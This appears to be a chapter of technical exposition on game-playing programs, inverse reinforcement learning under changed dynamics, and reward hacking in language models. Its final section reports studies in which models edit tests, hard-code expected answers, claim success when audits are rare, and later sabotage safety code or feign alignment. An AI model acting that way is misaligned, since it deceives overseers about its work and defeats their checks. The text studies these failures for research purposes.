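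Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher's Fluxplayer, which won in 2006, turned the win condition itself into a score. It used fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. In a simplified version, a fact that holds counts as 0.9 and one that doesn't counts as 0.1. If a condition needs both of two facts, the program multiplies their numbers. If either of two conditions is enough, it combines their scores a and b as

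1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

An empty column then scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for Red. One red mark raises this to 0.09, and two raise it to 0.81. The score therefore grows as Red gets closer to winning, and it comes entirely from the goal rule. Fluxplayer's actual formulas were more complex and also accounted for whether the game was about to end.

### Playing the game to the end

CadiaPlayer, built by Hilmar Finnsson and Yngvi Björnsson at Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 with a different approach. It played many simulated games to the end, scored them with the game's own goal rules and averaged the results. Most strong general game players after it did the same.

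The simulations don't treat all moves equally. In each position s near the start of a simulated game, the search picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the position and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move. The second term favours moves the search has rarely tried, and C sets how strongly. The search plays random moves for both sides once it goes beyond the part of the game it has already explored.

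In the 2×2 game, changing the win condition changes the evaluation. Suppose the new rules reverse the winner, so that Red scores 100 if Blue fills a row and 0 if Red fills a column. The table starts from the position above, where Red can mark the bottom left or the top right.

| Red's move | Goal score, original rules | Goal score, reversed rules | Simulated result, original rules | Simulated result, reversed rules |
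|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.81 | 0.10 | 100 | 0 |
| Top right | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 | 100 |

Both methods rank the bottom left highest under the original rules. When the rules are reversed, the simulations switch to the top right without retraining, because Blue then has to take the last cell and fill the bottom row.

The simplified goal score changes too, but it is the same for both moves, because Blue has one of the two cells in the bottom row either way. The score treats an empty cell and a red one alike, since neither is blue, even though Blue must take the empty cell and can never take the red one. A program that looked one move ahead would find that playing the bottom left loses at once, but on a larger board the loss might be too many moves away to find.

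If Red chose at random, the position would average 50 in both games. The search produces a higher average because it soon concentrates on the winning move. With results rescaled to between 0 and 1 and C set to 1, the losing move receives only about six of the first 1,000 simulations, so the average rises to about 0.99 on this scale. The average correctly rises under both sets of rules, because Red can force a win in both, as in the similar Misère Hex position.

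Simulation also depends less on how the rules are written. Two descriptions of the same game can contain different expressions, which produce different features but the same simulated games. Extra computing time is also easy to use, because the program can run more simulations.

The average result of random games can still be a poor guide to a position's value. In chess, for example, random players leave their queens undefended and rarely force checkmate. CadiaPlayer reduced the problem by favouring moves that had done well in earlier simulations. AlphaZero replaced the random games with a trained value function. This made the search much stronger, but the evaluation again depended on the rules used in training.

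### Language models that read formal rules

A language model can also read rules it has never seen, and it has knowledge of many other games. Świechowski and colleagues tested how accurately Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash could follow GDL descriptions of 35 games, including chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man. They compared the models' answers with those of an exact GDL interpreter.

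The table gives the percentage of answers that were completely correct. In the last three rows, the experimenters replaced all names except GDL's reserved words.

| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after one move | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| List of all legal moves | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Position after five given moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
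| Five legal moves of the model's choice and the resulting position | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |
| Five given moves, names replaced by random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Five given moves, names replaced by "term1", "term2" and so on | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Five given moves, names replaced by unrelated words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Predicting the position after a move was easier than listing every legal move. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct next position 85% of the time but a complete and correct list of legal moves only 15% of the time.

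Disguising the names made GPT-OSS lose at least three quarters of its correct answers. Świechowski and colleagues call the effect mild, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but not GPT-OSS. Unrelated everyday words caused the largest drop, perhaps because a word such as "forest" suggests a meaning that conflicts with its role in the game. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop from disguised names also grew with the length of the task, from 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten.

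The models' mistakes matter for altered rules because a model could fill in, without comment, a familiar rule that a designer removed on purpose. The description of a trading game called Farmers lacks two rules that common sense would supply, so a player who buys one kind of goods loses any other kind. The Gemini models let players keep their goods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the missing rules when the experimenters asked whether the description contained mistakes, but during the tests it had filled them in without comment.

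Some errors were in formatting rather than reasoning. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly found the right facts but misplaced brackets, and those answers scored zero. All four models are well behind the best current ones. The tasks covered starting positions, legal moves and what each move does, so the results don't show how well the models would apply a new win condition.

Small errors add up when a language model simulates a whole game. If each move had an independent 95.6% chance of being simulated correctly, a 40-move game would be free of errors about 17% of the time. A language model is therefore a poor replacement for the rule interpreter in a search that needs thousands of simulated games.

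### Writing the rules as a program

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates the game's rules into a Python program once, and a tree search then uses that program to play. The program contains functions that list the legal moves, update the position, detect the end of the game and assign the reward.

The method starts with a description of the rules in ordinary language and records of five games played with random moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a first version of the program. The records provide tests, such as whether the program predicts the position that followed a move. When a test fails, the model receives the error and revises the code, until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.

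Lehrach and colleagues used ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that no model could have trained on them. In five games, including backgammon and a new form of chess, both players see everything. The other five, including poker and gin rummy, hide some information, so the model also writes code to guess the hidden cards from what the player has seen.

The search ran 1,000 simulations before each move. Its main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly and had the same rules and game records. The search won or did equally well in nine of the ten games. The exception was Hand of War, one of the new card games.

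Much of this advantage may come from search, which Gemini did not have when it chose moves directly. In a closer test of the model's written rules, search played about as well with them as with the correct rules in the five games without hidden information. Small translation errors therefore made no visible difference in those games.

Gin rummy was harder because its scoring takes several steps. After 500 attempts, the program still failed about a quarter of the tests on new games according to the paper's table of results, or about a fifth according to its text. The search still beat Gemini at gin rummy, and Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's poor play. Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

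In a stricter version of the experiment, the game records left out hidden cards and the opponent's actions, so the program had to account for only what one player could see. For gin rummy, the code that guessed hidden information passed fewer than 10% of its tests on new games. Accuracy fell less in the other games. The search still matched or beat Gemini in all five games with hidden information.

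The model can also write a value function to evaluate positions where the search stops. It writes several and keeps the one that wins a tournament. Using a value function clearly improved play in Bargaining but made no difference in most other games. It also brings back the problem of stored evaluations, because the value function would stay the same if somebody changed the win condition and updated only the reward code.

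### Games that come without rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, does not give the player the rules. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, and the player has to discover how each game works and what counts as success. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number people need when they first play the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

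Scores were very low at first. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best verified score on the semi-private games, at 7.78%.

Part of the difficulty came from the harness, the software around the model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history to make room for more. An agent that forgets what it has learned about a game has to discover the same rules again.

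Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.33% to 95.35%, although the method reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 98.98%. The approach resembles the code world models of Lehrach and colleagues, except that the agent has to choose actions that reveal the rules.

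Several other systems work similarly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Tycho, which can delegate building and testing a game model to a separate program. Tycho scored 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986. Another system, Retrodict, must show that a proposed rule explains the recorded history before it takes any more actions.

By autumn, general-purpose models could do most of this without a specialized harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September when it kept its reasoning between moves. In one such setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Under the standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7%. In its notes, it described the games in a compact algebra of its own, with symbols for objects, positions and planned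 moves.

When Astra could run code, it also wrote tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

The table gives current scores. The first column comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and the second from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

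| Model | Listed score | Score under the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% |

Smaller systems have also improved. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a program that runs offline and scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, from agents that used one graphics card for nine hours. The agents tried short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. No network weights changed in response to the test games.

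AdA also adapts with fixed weights, but it holds what it has learned about a game only in its network's activity. Frieder's agents instead write a list of rules that a person could read and correct.

These scores show that current models can learn the rules and goals of small unfamiliar games. They are weaker evidence about familiar games with one altered rule, where habits learned under the old rule can interfere. The Decoder describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

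ARC-AGI-3 also gives players time to think, and its games are deterministic. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 adapted versions of popular app and computer games, many of which depend on timing. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, even though the game paused every second while the model chose its actions. This figure is probably out of date, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen a lot since then.

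### The price of recomputing

An evaluation computed from the current rules reflects any change to them, even one that no designer anticipated. A GDL description or a Python program can express rules that KataGo has no input for.

Searching takes time at every move. In the experiments by Lehrach and colleagues, a search without a value function could play ten random games from each new position it reached, or up to 10,000 games in 1,000 simulations. If each game lasted another 40 moves, the program would apply the rules 400,000 times to choose one move. The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues trained needs only one pass per move, but it can't take a new rule into account.

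The evaluation is also only as good as the written rules. Tests based on a few random games can miss an error in those rules. For example, a rule that matters in one random game out of ten has a 59% chance of not mattering in any of five. If a language model writes the familiar version of an altered rule, as the Gemini models did in Farmers, the program could pass every test and still be wrong.

Search can't correct such an error. Suppose the 2×2 game has the reversed win condition, but the program still contains the original one. The search will mark the bottom left and lose. Extra simulations make the mistake more certain, because about 994 of the first 1,000 go to the losing move.

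## Reward functions inferred from behaviour and used under new dynamics

A general game player can work out new evaluations because the rules specify what counts as winning. A complete objective for a task such as driving is hard to write down, but people can demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrator, called the expert, performs well under that function.

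The main attraction of inferring a reward function from behaviour is that it may transfer to new dynamics. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a program that learns from drivers on a closed test track but has to drive on city streets. If it copies the drivers' actions, it learns when to turn on the track, whereas if it infers what they were trying to achieve, it could work out new actions for the streets. This depends on inferring the right reward function, and many different ones fit the same behaviour.

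### Rewards that cancel out

Suppose Φ gives every state a number, chosen in any way at all. Adding the following term to the reward for each step leaves the best policy unchanged:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. It works because the additions cancel along any path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

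Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. The term left at the far end shrinks to zero through discounting, or is zero if the episode ends in a state where Φ is 0. All routes from the same starting state therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

Most of the theory assumes an expert who acts somewhat randomly but usually takes the better actions. The expert's action probabilities then show how much better one action is than another, which is more informative than seeing only the best action. Even so, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that demonstrations under fixed dynamics can't distinguish rewards that differ by shaping or only in situations the expert never reaches.

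### A learned reward that leads onto the broken bridge

In the earlier bridge example, an agent at a fork could reach a goal over a bridge or by a longer road. Suppose the agent now receives its reward of 1 on the step after it reaches the goal, so the reward depends only on the square it occupies. The extra delay multiplies the earlier values by 0.9. The goal is now worth 1, the bridge 0.9, the fork 0.81 and the first road square 0.729.

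If Φ happens to equal these values, shaping produces the rewards in the last column.

| Step | True reward | γΦ(next state) | Φ(current state) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to bridge | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Fork to road | 0 | 0.656 | 0.81 | −0.154 |
| Bridge to goal | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Collect the reward at the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The steps along the road also have a shaped reward of 0. An expert would prefer the bridge under either reward function, so an inverse method could learn the shaped reward function and store it as a reward for each state and action.

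Then the bridge breaks, and stepping forward from it ends the episode with no reward. Under the true reward, the bridge is now worth 0 from the fork and the road 0.656. Under the stored reward, the bridge is still worth 0 and the road −0.154, so the agent walks onto the bridge. In the original example, a deeper search replaced the outdated values. Here, knowing the new rules and searching to the end doesn't help, because the outdated values are part of the reward itself.

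The cancellation still holds if Φ is applied to the state the agent actually reaches. The step off the broken bridge then has a shaped reward of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the bridge is worth −0.81 from the fork and the road is again better by 0.656. The error comes from storing the shaping term by state and action, because the stored value is still based on the next state under the old dynamics.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

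Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method, AIRL, to keep the old dynamics out of the reward. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and trains the agent to take steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. Without restrictions, the classifier learns how much better or worse each action is under the original dynamics, much like the last column of the table. Fu and colleagues therefore split what it learns into two parts:

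f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g depends only on the current state, and h can absorb any shaping. If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic and suitably connected, g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant. For transfer, the method discards h and trains a new policy on g.

The experiments tested this on two changes. In a small maze, an agent that had learned to pass a wall on the left had to pass it on the right. The other test shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The table gives average scores over five runs.

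| What was transferred | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward, for comparison | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The ant had originally run sideways, but with the state-only reward it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It still scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. In the maze, the state-action reward transferred no better than a copied policy, because it encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

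The restriction is a drawback when the true reward depends on actions, for instance when it penalizes effort. That may be why, on a running task with no change of dynamics, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

The requirement that the dynamics be suitably connected also matters, and the bridge example doesn't meet it. A reward of 0.9 for standing on the bridge or on the last road square, with nothing at the goal, depends only on the state and gives the agent the same choice at the fork, 0.81 or 0.656. After the break, an agent with this reward would still head for the bridge. If the expert had been able to wait on any square, its behaviour would have ruled this reward out, because an expert rewarded for standing on the bridge would have stayed there.

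### How little one environment can settle

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied rewards that may also depend on the next state. For two standard models of a partly random expert, they found that as long as the dynamics stay the same, every reward that fits the expert's policy ranks all policies in the same order, so the ambiguity between these rewards is harmless.

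If the dynamics change in even one state, that guarantee no longer holds. Skalse and Abate measure how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that rewards that fit the same expert can differ by the maximum of 1 under the new dynamics.

They illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of these three moves, while another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1:

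(1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1

If moves to the left earn the opposite amounts and straight vertical moves earn 0, every action has the same average reward under both functions. An expert on the slippery grid would therefore behave identically under both. Once the floor stops being slippery, every move goes straight, so moving right earns more under one reward function and moving left earns more under the other.

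A small change in the discount factor can cause a similar problem. Suppose shaping adds 90 to the reward for entering a state and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.89, they leave a bonus of 1 for passing through the state, which could outweigh the task's real rewards. Larger shaping terms would leave a larger bonus.

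These are worst cases. A method biased toward simple reward functions might never learn one with such large cancelling terms, but the demonstrations alone don't rule out such a function.

### Learning from two experts

If demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave several rewards possible, demonstrations under another can eliminate some of them. For example, if an expert chose the road after the bridge broke, that choice would rule out the stored reward that penalizes the road.

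Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two experts are enough, for rewards that depend on the state and action. If an observer knows one expert's policy π exactly, the possible rewards are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T gives the dynamics and λ sets how random the expert is. Any choice of v produces a reward that fits the expert's behaviour, so one number per state remains undetermined. A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics gives another expression for r, with its own unknown v. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for each state and action.

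With 18 states and 5 actions, there are 90 equations for 36 unknowns. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. The equations therefore determine the reward up to a constant exactly when they have rank 35, meaning 35 of them are independent. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments of this size, and all met this condition. So did two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often a random move replaced the intended one.

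If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather does, no number of experts is enough to fully determine the reward. A reward for sunshine would leave every expert's behaviour unchanged, so the ambiguity is harmless unless new rules let the agent influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer. A reward learned from two experts is good enough for a third environment if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a windy grid, demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for a new pattern, although they did not fully determine the reward.

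### How different the dynamics need to be

In practice, an observer sees a limited number of demonstrations, so it never knows an expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition is then too weak to guarantee that the inferred reward transfers. In the paper's example, two experts in different environments both want to be in the first of two states. One expert's actions have no effect and the other's have almost none, so both act nearly at random. The slight effect is enough to satisfy the rank condition, yet the exact opposite of the true reward fits both experts' behaviour almost perfectly. An agent trained on this opposite reward performs very badly in a new environment where actions matter.

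They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. For each set of dynamics, the reward changes that demonstrations can't detect form a flat space, like a line or plane but usually with more dimensions. The true reward lies where the spaces for the two experts, shifted to fit their behaviour, meet. If two lines cross at a wide angle, a small error in either barely moves the crossing point, but if they are almost parallel, it can move the point a long way. The relevant angle θ ignores the constant shift that all the spaces share. If the learned reward makes both experts optimal to within ε̂, an agent trained on it under any dynamics loses at most

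ε = ε̂ / [C sin²(θ/2)]

where C depends on the task and the model of the expert. Reducing θ from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 91 times weaker. In a windy grid, with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle and the learned reward transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with reassigned actions.

The bound is a poor guide to how many demonstrations are needed. For the usual model of a partly random expert, one factor in the bound is the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 17 million.

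Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from one expert works approximately under sufficiently similar dynamics. Skalse and Abate found no such guarantee, but the results are compatible because the two papers allow different rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude rewards that depend on the next state and limit the size of the rewards, which rules out both the slippery-grid example and arbitrarily large cancelling terms.

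Another approach resolves the ambiguity by assumption. Hao and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, which leaves only one reward function that fits the expert's behaviour. They then learn this reward and the target environment's values together. Learning them in sequence passes errors from the first stage directly into the second. The joint method cancels most of that effect, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about the average reward.

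### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Collecting a demonstration usually takes more effort than changing the environment. A robotics laboratory can easily alter an object's weight or friction, but a skilled person has to perform each demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next.

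The method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. For each available environment, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to small changes in the weights. A strong response means that a demonstration would provide a lot of information about those weights. The method then picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has. Suppose it has 40 units of information about one weight and 2 about another. An environment that offers 4 more units about the first has a gain of 4/40 = 0.1, while one that offers 1 more unit about the second has a gain of 1/2 = 0.5 and is the better choice.

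These calculations need a rough estimate of the reward, so the algorithm first goes through all the environments in turn as a warm-up. After that, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the available set, the agent may have an additional loss that more demonstrations can't remove, because behaviour there can depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

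Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments, which differed either evenly or unevenly. The table shows the worst loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
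| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In both columns, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy. Inferring a reward worked better than copying only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Actively choosing which environments to observe made little difference when they differed evenly, since all were about equally worth observing. The version without a warm-up did best even though the guarantee doesn't cover it, so the warm-up is probably longer than necessary.

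In a further test with 100 small mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An agent learns nothing from such levels in regret-based training, but here they were informative because the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

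All of these environments were small enough for exact calculation, and the method assumed the correct features and degree of randomness in the expert's behaviour.

### Agents trained on a known reward

A designer who wrote the reward function doesn't need to infer it. After the dynamics change, they can retrain the agent on the same function or use it to guide a search. They only need to make sure that it scores what actually happens rather than the action taken. A reward for the action of stepping forward from the bridge would be as misleading after the break as the learned reward in the example.

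The same ambiguity arises when someone tries to infer a trained agent's goal from its behaviour. Training on the true reward or on a shaped version of it leads to the same best policy, so good behaviour under one set of dynamics can't show which reward, if either, describes the agent's goal. A proxy goal can go undetected for the same reason. These theorems describe which rewards fit an agent's behaviour, but they don't predict that it will pursue the wrong goal. Its actions under new dynamics depend on what its network learned, and may not maximize any simple reward.

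Training under varied dynamics plausibly helps for the same reason that observing several experts does: fewer rewards make the agent's behaviour optimal in every environment than in just one. It doesn't help if the win condition changes, since even a perfectly recovered reward for Hex is wrong for Misère Hex.

These methods are also a risky way to uncover a trained agent's goal, because they assume that the expert has adapted fully to each environment. An agent that steps onto the broken bridge because its values are outdated would look like an expert that wants to be there. Skalse and Abate found that, under one standard model of a partly random expert, misjudging how random the expert is still gives the right ranking of policies, but no other error in the model is guaranteed to be harmless.

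## Language models moved from one training environment to another

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning in many environments, each with an automatic check that decides whether an answer earns a reward. People then use the models on tasks with different checks, or with none. If a model passes a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, training still rewards it. The model may then carry into a new environment only a trick for that one check, a general habit of looking for tricks, or something broader.

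### How a flawed check teaches cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment that records both whether a model passes a test and whether it solves the task. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could answer 3 × 5 + 7. It can also edit the test or the problem. The training reward is 1 whenever the test passes. A separate score, which training never uses, is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. An answer that earns the reward without solving the original problem counts as cheating.

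When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models this way, two learned to cheat and the other six improved at arithmetic. They then tried fine-tuning models on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they kept every example that passed the test, so about 1.2% of the examples showed o4-mini cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat with reinforcement learning alone, but when it was first fine-tuned on these examples, it cheated on 96% of its final test problems. When they removed the cheating examples, the model almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the problems.

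Penalizing detected cheating during training also helped, and larger penalties reduced cheating more. If a successful cheat earns a reward of 1 − p, where p is the penalty, and an honest attempt earns 1 with probability q, honesty earns more reward on average only when q is above 1 − p. A penalty of 0.25 therefore favours honesty only on problems that the model solves honestly more than 75% of the time, while a penalty of 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%.

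### Cheating on other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues also tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and another language model judged which passing solutions involved cheating. The share judged to involve cheating rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

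The method of cheating changed too. In the number game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost always altered the test, while on HumanEval the models wrote the expected answers into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models carried over a tendency to exploit checks rather than a particular technique. However, the cheating rate is a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, so it also rises if fewer honest solutions pass. For example, four cheating solutions make up 4% of 100 passing solutions but 40% of ten.

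A model may also learn how to cheat without becoming more inclined to do so. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on some exploits and tested on others. Qwen models cheated more on the new exploits only when explicitly asked to, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models cheated more either way.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study with the University of Notre Dame in which researchers trained models in four flawed environments. In one, models graded their own answers and learned to claim success when audits were rare. In another, they learned to write summaries that shared many words with a reference text but were less useful. Learning one exploit generally helped models use or discover others, and models fine-tuned on a cheating model's output cheated more. The article gives no rates,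 so the size of these effects can't be compared with the HumanEval results.

Cheating can also carry over without any training, because a model's cheating rate depends partly on what it has recently seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents shared a record of their teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen only an empty record.

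### From cheating to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that the effects could spread much further. Claude models that had learned to cheat in Anthropic's coding environments later sabotaged safety-related code, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two more models on a wider range of flawed coding environments. The table compares the three experiments.

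| | Anthropic | UK AISI | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20b and 120b) | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b |
| How models learned of the exploits | Documents or prompts | Documents or prompts | Trial and error |
| Exploits available | Three | Three | Many, some specific to one problem |
| Wider misbehaviour | Strong and consistent | Inconsistent | Almost none |

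Golechha and colleagues gave some models a prompt that described the exploits and said not to use them. They trained others on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the exploits. All four models learned to cheat in most runs when given the prompts, but only the Olmo models did when trained on the documents.

The measure of wider misbehaviour averages six evaluations. The highest score in the document experiment was 12.8%, from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. But this model scored 65% on Frame Colleague and no more than 5.5% on any other evaluation, so Frame Colleague accounts for about five sixths of its average. An Olmo model of the same size also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour when it trained with the exploits disabled. The evidence that cheating caused the increase is stronger for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, which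 scored clearly higher than its comparison model, even though its scores were only about 6%.

The Redwood models cheated more often than before in coding environments they had not trained on, and sometimes invented new exploits. They scored close to zero on the same kinds of misbehaviour evaluations, except for one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. However, in a maze task where they could have found and exploited the scoring program, they seldom looked for it. In other tasks, they often tried one exploit and then stopped. The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a set of strategies for familiar kinds of tasks and only a weak general drive to use them.

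### Why the results differ

The models' earlier training probably matters. A small share of bad examples was enough to change what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from the same flawed check, while Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat even after seeing such examples. Golechha and colleagues found that training on the synthetic documents raised the misbehaviour scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. The documents may lead a model to associate cheating with malicious characters, but they can't fully explain the wider misbehaviour, because it also appeared in some models that learned about the exploits from prompts alone.

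Both Redwood models did develop wider misbehaviour when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on insecure code, a method that Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025.

The Redwood researchers suggest that training on a wider range of exploits may make cheating less likely to become part of a model's character. A model that repeats a few exploits might come to treat cheating as part of what it is, while one that needs a different exploit for each problem might learn separate skills. This would differ from XLand, where training on varied goals helped agents follow new ones. The researchers proposed their explanation after seeing their results, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to test it.

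How developers describe cheating during training may also matter. With inoculation prompting, they tell the model that it may or should exploit the check, then remove this instruction when they use the model. This is meant to teach the model to follow an instruction rather than to disobey its developers. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced wider misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results with an Olmo model, whose scores on the two most affected evaluations were highest with inoculation prompts. The Redwood researchers instead told their models in strong terms never to cheat. Cheating fell briefly and then returned, but wider misbehaviour did not increase.

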